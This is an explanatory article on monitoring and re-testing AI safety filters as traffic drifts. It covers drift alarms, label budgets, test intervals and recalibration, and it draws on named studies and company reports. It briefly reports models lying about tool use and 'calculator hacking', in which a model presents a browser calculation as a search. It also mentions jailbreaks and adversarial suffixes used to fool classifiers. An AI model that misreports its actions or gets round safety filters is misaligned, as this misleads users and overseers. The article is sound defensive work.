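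The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs. Leong counted a detection as valid only if the alarm came after the shift began and the control stream set off no alarm, which happened in 694 runs, or 86.8%. The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. In 68 of them the alarm came before the shift, in 45 the control stream also set off an alarm, and 7 had both problems.

With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The table gives the average number of shifted prompts before a valid alarm, with both window sizes combined.

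| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Mixed-language prompts | Long contexts | Public jailbreaks | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

Adversarial suffixes are strings of characters that a program has optimised to fool a classifier. They were the slowest shift to detect with DeBERTa and among the fastest with the two guard models, so an operator can't assume that alarm settings tested on one classifier will suit another.

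These shifts were much easier to detect than most real ones, because the traffic changed from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The alarms also don't measure lost accuracy, since a classifier that recognised every harmful prompt in the new traffic would have set them off quickly too.

The long-context runs show that an alarm doesn't require harmful content. Leong had hidden harmful passages inside long harmless texts, but the software cut each text to its first 1,000 characters, so in 200 of the 300 examples the classifiers received only harmless text. DeBERTa's monitor still raised an alarm after about 25 prompts on average. In two other groups, the language model that was supposed to rewrite the harmful prompts sometimes refused, and the test included its refusal instead of a rewritten prompt. The "public jailbreaks" were real, but Leong did not arrange them by date, so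 they don't show how quickly a monitor would detect a gradual change in jailbreaks.

Leong also simulated shifts that affected only part of the traffic. With DeBERTa and a window of 100 scores, the KS monitor detected the shift in 80% of runs only when at least 20% of the prompts changed. CUSUM detected changes that affected only 4% of prompts, the lowest share tested, after about 930 prompts. The simulation drew its scores from an idealised curve and started each detector at the moment of the shift, so detection would probably be harder on real traffic. Even 4% is forty times a prevalence of 1 in 1,000. Larger samples would reveal smaller changes, but also more harmless ones.

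A larger reference sample also helped. In another test, 30% of prompts changed gradually, and the KS monitor detected the change in 4 of 10 streams with a reference of 100 scores and in all 10 with a reference of 500.

False alarms were a bigger problem. The rate on control streams ranged from 2% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa, and these figures may be too low because the control streams shared prompts with the streams Leong used to set the limits. A million prompts a day would fill 2,000 streams of 500 prompts, the size used in the test, so a service with that much traffic would get between 40 and 190 false alarms a day if the rates held. It would need a much higher alarm limit or far larger windows.

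All the harmless prompts in the main experiment came from one collection. When Leong tested DeBERTa's monitor on 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing and computer code, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. It fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the alarm limit using a representative sample of the mixed traffic.

Creative writing caused most of the false alarms. Before the test, Leong had removed the 62% of creative prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, but the rest still had an unusual pattern of scores. A real service can't remove such prompts, so its false-alarm rate before recalibration might be even higher. Results for CUSUM were contradictory. In one run its false-alarm rate reached nearly 100% on mixed traffic, and in another it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong did not find out why, so CUSUM's promising results in the simulation are not enough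 to recommend it without a test on the operator's own traffic.

For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference, which the monitor keeps updating with recent traffic. This prevents alarms about ordinary seasonal changes but can hide a slow decline. If traffic changes slightly each week and the reference always comes from the week before, no single comparison will look alarming. An operator can also keep a fixed reference and compare traffic against it less often.

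### Estimating prevalence and accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate how prevalence or accuracy has changed, rather than only signalling that a change has occurred. They combine an old labelled test with new unlabelled traffic, so they must assume that something has stayed the same since the test.

Black-box shift estimation assumes that only prevalence has changed. For a filter with a yes-or-no verdict, it applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to the new flag rate, replacing the labeller's recall and false-positive rate with the filter's, as measured in the old test.

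Suppose that in the old test the filter had a recall of 80% and made 1,000 correct flags and 1,000 false ones per million items. If it now flags 1,250 items per million, the formula gives a prevalence of about 0.031%, down from 0.125%. About 250 of those flags would then be correct, for a precision of 20%. If the formula gives a negative number, the false-positive rate has almost certainly changed and the estimate is worthless.

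Average thresholded confidence assumes instead that the classifier's confidence is as good a guide to its errors as before. The operator takes a labelled sample and finds the confidence level where the number of items below it equals the number the classifier got wrong. The share of new items above that level is the estimated new accuracy. On all traffic, this share would mostly reflect harmless items, so the method is more useful on flagged items, where accuracy is the same as precision. In the example, precision was 50%, so the operator chooses the score that half of the flagged items exceeded. If only 32% of flagged items exceed it the following week, the estimated precision is 32%.

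The next table compares the two methods after three possible changes. It assumes that 80% of the original correct flags and 20% of the original false ones scored above the chosen level.

| Change, per million items | True precision | Black-box estimate | Confidence estimate | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of every kind fall to a quarter | 20% | 20% | 32% | 80% |
| A harmless topic adds 2,000 false flags, all below the chosen level | 25% | 75% | 25% | 80% |
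| 1,250 new violations arrive and the filter misses them all | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |

The black-box method is correct when only prevalence changes, but it treats the harmless topic as a rise in abuse and wrongly shows the filter improving. The confidence method handles the harmless topic correctly because the new false flags have low scores, as errors did in the old test. It would have been wrong if those flags had scored high. Its estimate is also too optimistic in the first row, because some of the remaining harmless flags have high scores.

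Neither method detects the missed violations. The filter gave them low scores, so the flagged items look the same as before. The black-box method still assumes a recall of 80%, and the confidence method, applied to flagged items, doesn't estimate recall. Applying it to the unflagged items wouldn't help, because it would count a very low score on a violation as a confident, correct decision to pass it.

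No method can detect every kind of shift without new labels. Suppose the filter passes 1,000 posts containing an emoji that may have become a code for selling drugs. The posts, scores and embeddings are the same whether or not it has, so any calculation based on them gives the same result. But if the emoji has become a code, recall has fallen by almost half. To find out, someone who knows what the emoji means has to label some of the posts.

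### Leong's failed automatic adaptation

Leong also tested whether software could correct the classifier's output after an alarm without new labels. The method, conformal prediction, replaces the classifier's single label with a set of possible labels that should include the correct one at least 90% of the time. If the set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither, the system abstains. Old labelled examples determine how confident the classifier must be to exclude a label. After an alarm, the software gives more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new traffic.

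To calculate the weights, the software trained a simple model to distinguish old embeddings from new ones. Each embedding had between 768 and 4,096 numbers, which was usually enough for this model to separate the two groups perfectly. For three of the four classifiers, the model rated every old example as completely unlike the new traffic, so the software gave them all the minimum weight. Because the weights were equal, the adaptation did almost nothing, and the software gave no warning that it had failed.

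On paraphrased harmful prompts, reweighting raised the share of Llama Guard's label sets that included the correct label from only 17.5% to 19%. DeBERTa was the exception, improving from 39.5% to 78.5%. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers fixed the weights in some cases. For Llama Guard on public jailbreaks, the share of sets with the correct label then rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. Reweighting failed again when the embeddings were compressed to 128 numbers.

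Even the successful results may not mean better decisions. A system abstains by returning both labels, which always include the correct one, so it could score 100% by abstaining on every item. Leong did not measure how often the systems abstained. The old examples were also all harmless, while the new prompts were all harmful. Reweighting harmless examples can't show how a classifier scores harmful ones, which would have required labelled violations.

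## How often should a filter be re-evaluated?

Unlabelled traffic can suggest that a filter may need re-evaluation, but the re-evaluation itself requires people to label new items. The operator has to decide whether they should do this on fixed dates, after particular events, or a little every day.

### Dates, events and daily samples

A full test on a fixed schedule, such as every six months, is easy to staff and audit. It also happens when nobody suspects a problem, so it can catch a slow decline. However, a failure may go unnoticed until the next test. If a filter is equally likely to fail at any time, a six-monthly test comes 13 weeks after the failure on average. Testing in the same month every year may also sample unusual traffic each time, for example during the school holidays.

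Re-testing a filter after specific events uses the labels when its performance is most likely to have changed. The obvious events are a new version of the classifier or of the chat model whose replies it checks, a policy edit, a new product or language, and a drift alarm. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has a similar list for deciding when to re-test AI models. It includes new tools, fine-tuning, the ability to read longer texts, and outside discoveries such as new ways around safeguards.

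A new product should trigger a test. According to OpenAI's moderation guide, seven of its model's thirteen categories, including hate and harassment, work only on text, and an image sent without text scores 0 in all seven. If a forum using this model added image uploads, the model would never flag a hateful picture as hate, and the forum couldn't detect this problem from its precision figures.

A change in recent labels can also trigger a re-evaluation. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) examines a system that reuses stored answers to similar questions. For one brand, fine-tuning had failed because the share of borderline matches that were correct had changed since the training period. Two simple monitors of that share both raised an alarm in the fifth of eight batches. The paper proposes re-tuning after such an alarm instead of on a schedule. But the researchers had already diagnosed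 the shift when they tried the monitors, so the result is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur.

Event triggers fail when the operator doesn't hear about the event. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. They compared reviewers' scores for 2,611 interviews from March to August 2026 with the company's log of software changes. The agent's overall score changed mostly between logged releases, and the largest jump came about seven weeks after the previous release. An unlogged change, an update by the model's vendor or a different mix of candidates could have caused it. Similarly, people who find a way past a content filter don't tell its operator, and alarms based on the filter's scores often miss them.

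Labelling a small random sample every day can catch changes that nobody logged, and the operator can later work out roughly when they began. But each day's figure is very noisy, and the labelling work never stops. On a chat service, people also have to read some private conversations every day.

Most operators would do best to combine the three approaches. They can take a daily sample to keep a continuous record, take a larger one-off sample when an event prompts it, and set a maximum time between full tests.

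### How long it takes to collect enough labels

The smallest loss that matters determines how many violations a comparison needs. If reviewers label random items, the time to find them is

days = violations needed / (labels per day × prevalence)

The table uses the earlier sample sizes for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a recall of 90%.

| Recall falls to | Violations needed | Days at 2 found per day | Days at 10 per day | Days at 50 per day |
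|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 690 | 345 | 69 | 14 |
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| 70% | 62 | 31 | 6 | Just over 1 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 2 | Less than 1 |

An operator that finds 10 violations a day therefore needs 20 days of data to detect a ten-point loss, plus an earlier 20 days to compare with. If 1 item in 10,000 is a violation, finding 10 a day requires labeling 100,000 randomly sampled items a day. Stratified sampling reduces the labeling, but the violations it finds have unequal weights, so ten of them may provide less information than ten from a random sample.

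Traffic can change within the 20 days, and pooling the results can hide a short drop in recall. If recall is 90% for 15 days and 70% for the other five, the filter catches 170 of 200 violations. That is not significantly worse than catching 180 of 200 in the period before (p is about 0.13).

Traffic volume also limits how quickly a service can detect a loss, whatever its labelling budget. A service that receives 50,000 items a day at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 gets about five violations a day. Even if reviewers read everything, they would need 40 days to find 200. The service can detect large losses quickly, but detecting a five-point loss would take at least four months.

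These calculations give the shortest useful interval. The best interval may be longer, because tests cost money. Zhang and Esposito adapt a formula from factory quality control:

h = √(2c / (κq))

Here h is the number of weeks between tests, c is the cost of a test, q measures how fast performance drifts, and κ (kappa) measures the cost of misjudging performance. Suppose a test costs $4,000 and recall drifts unpredictably with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a week, so q is 2², or 4. Suppose also that misjudging recall costs $50 a week for each squared point of error, so κ is 50. An error of 2 points then costs $200 a week, and an error of 10 points costs $5,000 a week.

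After a test, the expected squared error of the recall estimate grows by 4 each week. If the filter is tested every h weeks, the squared error averages 2h, which costs $100h a week. Each test costs $4,000, or $4,000/h a week. The total cost is lowest when these two weekly costs are equal, at h = √40, or about six weeks. If recall drifts twice as fast, the best interval halves to about three weeks.

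The formula assumes that each test's error is small compared with the drift between tests. At a recall of 90%, a test with 200 violations has an expected squared error of 4.5, which is small compared with the 25 or so that drift adds in six weeks. A test with 20 violations has an expected squared error of 45, so the formula would no longer apply.

### Checking the results every day

An operator with a daily sample can track recall over a rolling window, such as the most recent 200 violations. If the sample contains 10 violations a day, the window covers 20 days. If recall then drops overnight from 90% to 70%, the rolling figure falls by only one point a day and takes ten days to reach 80%. With a window of 50 violations, it would fall by four points a day, but the estimate would be less precise, with a 95% interval of 79% to 96% at a recall of 90%.

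Today's window shares 190 of its 200 violations with yesterday's, so comparing the two is almost useless, and the operator needs a separate reference period. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), which tests a loan-prediction model, measures each year's drift against the previous three years instead of the whole history. This keeps outdated conditions out of the comparison, but any rolling reference can hide a slow decline.

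Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If an operator adds each day's labels to a running total and applies an ordinary 5% test every day for 20 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas (*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, 2021), an ordinary bound with a 10% error rate kept to that rate when checked once but soon exceeded it when checked repeatedly.

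Sequential tests allow repeated checks. The classic version, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, needs only multiplication. Suppose recall used to be 90% and the operator wants to know whether it has fallen to 80%. The operator starts with 1 and updates this number for each violation reviewers find. If the filter caught the violation, the operator multiplies the number by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, because catches are slightly less likely at the lower recall. If the filter missed it, the operator multiplies by 0.2/0.1, or 2.

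If recall is still 90%, the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the operator checks it. If recall has fallen to 80%, the number reaches 20 after roughly 75 violations on average, or about a week at 10 violations a day.

Much of this speed comes from treating the old recall as exactly 90%. If the operator measured it on 200 violations, the 95% interval runs from 85% to 93%. If recall had been 85% all along, the test would eventually raise an alarm even though nothing had changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this by calculating an upper limit for the old error rate and a lower limit for the new one that stays valid at every check. Their test raises an alarm only when the new lower limit exceeds the old upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

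The test therefore doesn't raise an alarm for changes that do little harm. Among distortions of handwritten digit images, only moving the digits consistently caused an alarm, although people would probably consider it the mildest.

Sequential tests are slow to detect a decline that follows a long period of good results. After 180 catches and 20 misses, Wald's number is about 0.0007, and a later decline has to raise it to 20 to trigger an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test has a similar weakness when it averages errors since the start. The operator can start a new test every day and keep the older ones running, but this produces more false alarms. If each test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, false alarms are guaranteed only to be at least 20 days apart on average. Lowering the limit to 0.1% raises this to 1,000 days, but real declines then take longer to detect.

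Adding machine labels to human ones can sometimes reveal a harmful shift sooner. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined machine labels with a small number of human labels in a sequential test, and got earlier alarms in experiments with images, language models and telecommunications. The test's limit on false alarms holds even if the machine labels are poor, but the gain in speed depends on their quality and may be small when violations are rare.

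### Has the filter changed, or the traffic?

Suppose a filter's measured recall was 90% in January and 78% in June, on samples containing 200 violations each, and the company updated the filter in April. The two figures alone don't show whether the update or a change in traffic caused the fall. To help tell which, the company can run both versions of the filter on both samples, if it kept the January filter and sample.

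| | January sample | June sample |
|---|---|---|
| January filter | 180 caught (90%) | 150 caught (75%) |
| June filter | 184 caught (92%) | 156 caught (78%) |

Each column shows both filters on the same traffic. The updated filter's recall was two points higher on the January sample and three points higher on the June sample, differences that could easily be due to chance. Each row shows one filter on both samples, and recall is about 15 points lower in June. The change in traffic caused the drop, so going back to the January filter would not help.

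The same drop from 90% to 78% could have the opposite explanation. If the June filter had caught 160 of the January violations (80%), and the January filter had caught 176 of the June ones (88%), then the update would account for ten points of the drop and the change in traffic for two.

An update to the filter and a change in traffic may also do little harm separately but more harm together. Suppose the June filter catches 91% of January violations and the January filter catches 89% of June violations, but the June filter catches only 78% of June violations. The update made the filter worse at content that was rare in January, so a developer who tested it only on the January sample would have approved it.

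For this comparison, the operator has to keep a working copy of the old filter, including its threshold. Both samples must be random or properly weighted, because the January filter would have a recall of 100% on a sample of items it had flagged. If privacy rules require the operator to delete old conversations, the operator can still run both filters on current traffic and fill in one column.

Reviewers can also change. Zhang and Esposito found that two reviewers who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The average score levelled off when the stricter one joined, but after correcting for who was scoring, the researchers found that the agent had improved by about half a standard deviation over the study. For a filter, the same people should label both samples under the same version of the policy, even if this means relabelling the January items.

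Customers who use another company's classifier may not be able to run the old version. The examples in OpenAI's guide use "omni-moderation-latest", a model the company keeps upgrading, and the guide doesn't say how often customers will need to recalibrate their thresholds. A customer can watch for changes by sending the same few hundred items every week and comparing the scores. If the scores change noticeably, the model has probably changed, and the thresholds need to be checked on newly labelled traffic.

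### How a fixed test set ages

A fixed test set works well for detecting changes in a filter. Since the items stay the same, any change in the verdicts must come from the filter or the software around it. The set can also show that an update has broken something that used to work. But it can't detect a change in traffic, because an unchanged filter will get the same result on it every time.

A fixed test set also becomes less useful over time. It lacks new kinds of violations, and policy edits make some of its labels wrong. Developers who repeatedly choose the version that scores best on it will gradually fit the filter to those items. Public test sets can end up in the training data too.

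In June 2026, OpenAI published moderation results from tests it had run 21 months earlier, in September 2024. The scores cover only text, although the model also accepts images. They also come only from public data, although OpenAI trains and tests the model on production data too. The results are a reasonable guide to how that version handles the public examples, but a customer in December 2026 can't tell from them how well it handles slang and scams from the past two years.

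Old test data can still be informative. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. They then measured how often the replies were bad in each of 19 ways. For three GPT-5-series models, these rates were on average within about a factor of three of the rates in real use.

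The test set was more out of date for some kinds of misbehaviour than for others. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds connected with agent-like work, such as lying about the use of tools, as for the rest. Few people used chat models for such work in 2023. The errors may also have arisen because WildChat's contributors, who had agreed to publish their conversations, avoided sensitive subjects.

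### How well old traffic predicts new traffic

OpenAI has tested this directly with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take past ChatGPT conversations and replace the old model's last reply with one from a new model. A grading model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the resulting rates are a forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers grade real traffic in the same way and compare the rates with the forecast.

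OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast of how often a behavior would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

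Williams and colleagues used a comparison much like the one for filters to separate two sources of error. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period and on conversations from the GPT-5.2 period, which were six to fifteen weeks older. The older conversations changed the forecast by a factor of about 2.5 at most. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved.

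A factor of 2.5 is reassuring for a forecast, but a change in prevalence that large matters for a filter's precision. The earlier filter had a precision of 47% at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000. If prevalence fell by a factor of 2.5, its precision would drop to 26%, and if prevalence rose by the same factor, its precision would increase to 69%. The study measured only how often a model misbehaves, so it provides no evidence on how quickly a filter's measured recall goes out of date.

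For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. But the simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. So last period's figure is a decent guess until something important changes, though more than half of the rates changed by that much.

The researchers also found that a typical behaviour's rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed when a new model arrived, although the largest changes came with new models. Changes to OpenAI's hidden instructions for its models may explain some of the variation while a model was in use. An operator who re-tested only at each new release would miss much of the variation between releases.

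Williams and colleagues suspect that the most recent traffic gives the best forecasts. OpenAI cautions that forecasts from past conversations can be misleading after a major product change, a world event or a change of season. It also says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, which rules out measuring some of the violations filters are meant to catch.

### Do the published intervals rest on evidence?

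Official guidance mostly doesn't specify an interval. AISI recommends that developers "regularly reassess their safeguards" because new jailbreaks may appear. Signatories to the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the chapter's risk process applies before major decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one. NIST, the US standards agency, said in a March 2026 report that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems after release are still "nascent".

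Company policies are sometimes more specific. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three such policies by the evaluation group METR, found that they typically call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic commits to reassessing its safeguards against biological and other weapons at least once a year. It also promises a review before it introduces a new kind of model, product or access, and corrective action within 30 days of learning about a change that seriously weakens the case for the safeguards.

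Anthropic gives no evidence for choosing a year, and some of its other estimates suggest that much can happen in that time. It says it can often fix a weakness in its classifiers within one to ten days, and it expects highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on up to 10–20% of days. The annual review makes more sense as a backstop for the company's bug bounty and monitoring, but a year is long even for that. The configuration error that left Anthropic's filters off for some contractors began in the month of this report and lasted eleven months, so it could have begun and ended between two annual reviews.

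The best-supported interval comes from the interviewing agent. Zhang and Esposito estimate that about five weeks after an evaluation, the uncertainty about the agent's performance was as large as the biggest change they had seen around a software release. They had only 14 batches of scores, so the plausible range is 1 to 21 weeks. Most of the agent's critical failures involved audio and video getting out of sync, so there is little reason to expect a content filter's performance to change at the same speed.

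An operator can roughly estimate how fast its own filter's recall drifts from a daily sample. Suppose reviewers find 300 violations a month, recall is about 90%, and monthly recall estimates typically differ by 5 points from one to the next. Chance alone would produce differences of about 2.4 points. Subtracting the square of the chance difference from the square of the observed difference leaves 25 − 6 = 19, which corresponds to a real drift of roughly 2 to 3 points a week. The operator can use this drift figure in the formula for the interval and update it as more months of labels come in.

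## What should an operator do when performance has changed?

How an operator should respond to a change depends on its cause, and a single figure can change for many reasons. Since early 2025, Meta has reported five changes in the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, which Meta measures as a share of views.

| Period | Change in prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | From 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% | People shared more of it, and Meta was working to reduce wrongful removals |
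| Second quarter of 2025 | Rise | Changes made to reduce wrongful removals |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Rise | Largely new training and procedures for reviewers |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | From 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| First half of 2026 | From 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Retraining a classifier would have been the wrong response to the third of these. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the new training affected how reviewers labelled the samples used to measure prevalence, so measured prevalence could rise even if the posts were no worse. In the most recent case, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the filters may have worked as well as before while more violent material arrived. Retraining also doesn't fix software faults, such as the bug reported in Meta's *Integrity Reports,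 H1 2026* (2026), which more than doubled false positives for a very brief part of the fourth quarter.

After ruling out faults and changes in labelling, the operator can check whether a filter update caused the problem by running the old and new versions on both old and new samples. If the update caused it, the operator can go back to the previous version. Changes in traffic or policy need other remedies.

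### Correcting for a change in prevalence

If only prevalence has changed, the classifier still ranks items as well as before, but its scores no longer mean the same thing. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the standard correction. Suppose a score p was the true probability of a violation when prevalence was π. At a new prevalence π′, the probability is

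p′ = (π′/π) p / [(π′/π) p + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π))(1 − p)]

If prevalence falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.16/(0.16 + 0.2002), or about 0.44. The calculation is easier with odds, the form used in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025). A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. When prevalence falls to a fifth, the odds also fall to about a fifth, which gives 0.8 to 1, or a probability of about 0.44.

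Some classifiers need this correction from their first day in use. If half of the training examples were violations, a score of 0.99 means a 99% probability of a violation on traffic with the same mix. On traffic where 1 item in 1,000 is a violation, the same score means a probability of only about 9%.

The operator has to know the new prevalence. Saerens and colleagues also show how to estimate it without labels, by correcting all the scores, taking their average as the new prevalence, and repeating until the estimate stops changing. They tested this on artificial data, with a classifier trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up 10% of the new data, the method estimated 14.7%, and an older method based on the classifier's error rates estimated 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the new method's estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved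 with the true prevalence. But an error of nearly five percentage points is far too large for measuring a prevalence of 0.1%, so filter operators need a labelled sample.

The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so for a filter with one threshold, correcting the scores and keeping the threshold at 0.8 has the same effect as raising the threshold to about 0.95 on the uncorrected scores. The table shows what moving the threshold might do to the earlier filter after prevalence has fallen to 1 in 5,000. The counts are per million items.

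| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Items to review | Precision | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered | 95% | 0.3% | 3,189 | 6% | 10 |
| Unchanged | 90% | 0.1% | 1,180 | 15% | 20 |
| Raised | 75% | 0.02% | 350 | 43% | 50 |

Raising the threshold avoids flagging 800 harmless items but lets through 30 more violations. That is probably worthwhile if the filter deletes items automatically, but it may not be if reviewers check every flag and can keep up.

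Meta made this trade on a large scale in 2025. In January, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would require much higher confidence before removing content and would therefore "catch less bad stuff". According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), wrongful removals in the United States halved by the end of March, while violent content on Facebook became more common. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that mistakes had fallen by more than 75% and that the company then took steps to counter the rise in violent content. These results don't isolate the effect of the thresholds, because Meta also switched off some error-prone systems and added layers of review.

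### Repairing a filter for new content

*Shift Happens* (2021) notes that a classifier may do worse after covariate shift, when the mix of content changes, unless it is perfect. The operator should label a sample of the new content and check the classifier's scores against those labels.

Suppose a filter flags everything above 0.8, and harmless horror fiction often scores between 0.8 and 0.9, while real threats on the same forum score above 0.95. The classifier ranks the threats above the fiction, so the operator can recalibrate it, using new labels to refit how scores map to probabilities, or set a higher threshold for fiction. A separate threshold works only if the software can recognise fiction, and people may start to disguise threats as stories. If threats in coded slang score 0.05, like ordinary chat, no threshold will separate the two, and the developers have to retrain the classifier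 on labelled examples. Both fixes need new labels, since Leong's attempt at automatic adaptation without them mostly failed.

Xin and colleagues tested how much a small retraining set can help by updating their two toxicity classifiers with 800 recent comments each, changing only a small part of each model. Recall rose from 0.845 to 0.878 on the later news comments and from 0.711 to 0.852 on DynaHate, the examples written to fool classifiers. The published figures imply that the first classifier still flagged about 21% of harmless comments, so it had become better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. On DynaHate, the share of harmless examples flagged rose from about 63% to 71%, so some of the extra recall came from flagging more of everything, which a lower threshold would also have done.

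The researchers chose the 800 comments to include toxic ones that the classifier had scored low and harmless ones it had scored high, which required labels for every comment in the pool. DynaHate needed 1,500 labels for this and another 1,500 for setting the new threshold. The chosen comments appeared to work better than 800 random ones, which gave a recall of 0.850 on the news comments and 0.817 on DynaHate. But although the paper says all versions had the same test set, its error counts imply that only a third of the news comments used to test the random version were toxic, compared with half for the others. This makes the comparison unreliable.

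### Relabelling after a policy change

Retraining on labels from before a policy edit would teach the classifier the old policy. Operators should first relabel a test sample under the new rules, then measure the existing filter on it. If only a narrow rule has changed, they can focus on the items it affects, but should also check some others in case the new wording covers more than its writers intended.

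Labels also need dates, and sometimes other details, such as who posted the content. In 2023, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, described how Meta changed its rules on videos of hostages taken in the Hamas attack on Israel. Meta removed the videos at first. Around 20 October, it began to allow them with a warning screen when they were shared for purposes such as news reporting, but only from accounts on a special list. On 16 November, it extended this to all accounts, but only for new posts. For about four weeks, the right label for a video therefore depended on who had posted it. A training set that recorded only the video and the verdict would contain contradictory examples.

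Some newer classifiers take the written policy as part of their input. *CoPE* (2025) describes a model with 9 billion parameters, trained on policies that contradict one another so that it learns to follow whichever one it is given. An operator can change the policy without retraining the model, but still needs to test it on items labelled under the new policy, because the model may misapply the new wording.

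### Regime-Conditional Verification

Sandoval and Topcu developed a method, Regime-Conditional Verification, that corrects a classifier's verdicts without changing the classifier. It uses probes, like the one in Anthropic's filter, that take the numbers the classifier computes internally and estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. Passed and blocked items have separate probes because a wrong pass misses a violation, whereas a wrong block stops something harmless. If a probe estimates that a verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it.

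The researchers tested this on three classifiers and two datasets. GPT-5-Nano, a small language model, applied a written policy to produce the reference labels. Agreement with those labels rose in all six classifier-dataset combinations, and the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the violations the classifiers had missed. The probes also raised recall on the added clause about agreeing to harmful requests. On one dataset, recall on that clause came within 1.8 points of recall on the rules the classifiers had learned in training, so the method can help with concept shift too.

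Some of these gains would block too many harmless items on live traffic. With Llama-Guard-3 on one dataset, the probes caught 70% of the missed violations, but the share of harmless items blocked rose from 4.9% to 8.0%. If 1 in 1,000 items were violations, the filter would wrongly block about 31,000 more items per million and catch at most a few hundred more violations. On the other dataset, wrongful blocks fell.

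The probes also provide a drift alarm. The monitor counts how often the estimated chance of a correct verdict falls below 50% and below 95%, separately for passed and blocked items, and uses a cumulative sum to detect a lasting increase. Sandoval and Topcu tested it on recorded traffic filtered by Llama-Guard-3, adding one category of harm at a time and raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor detected all ten categories in all ten runs of each. At detection, the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic.

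By then, roughly 400 items from the new category had arrived. The 11.5% includes harmless items, but it is still 115 times the total share of violations on a service where 1 in 1,000 items breaks the rules. A new kind of abuse that doubled violations on such a service would add only 0.1% to its traffic. The number of items needed to detect a change is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting this one could take about 13,000 times as many.

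The monitor also gave false alarms in 14 of 90 runs with no new category. A simpler monitor that compared the classifier's scores using the KS statistic gave no false alarms and detected every new category, at a median share of 13.4%. The probes' main advantage is therefore that they can help with the repair.

After an alarm, the researchers labelled 300 new items, refitted the probes and tested them on a separate 300. They accepted the new probes if, compared with before the shift, recall had fallen by no more than five percentage points and the share of harmless items blocked had risen by no more than five. If the probes failed, the researchers added labels 300 at a time, up to 1,200. The probes passed in 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt, and the median number of labels used was 600, including those for the test. When the researchers kept adding labels until they ran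 out of data, the probes passed in 87 episodes.

The word "restored" overstates what the repairs did. Recall improved in only 44 of the 79 successful episodes, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. In the 35 episodes without improvement, the old probes had caught at least as many violations on the same test items, so they already met the recall requirement. The median improvement was 1.4 points, which is smaller than the standard error of each recall estimate (three to seven points).

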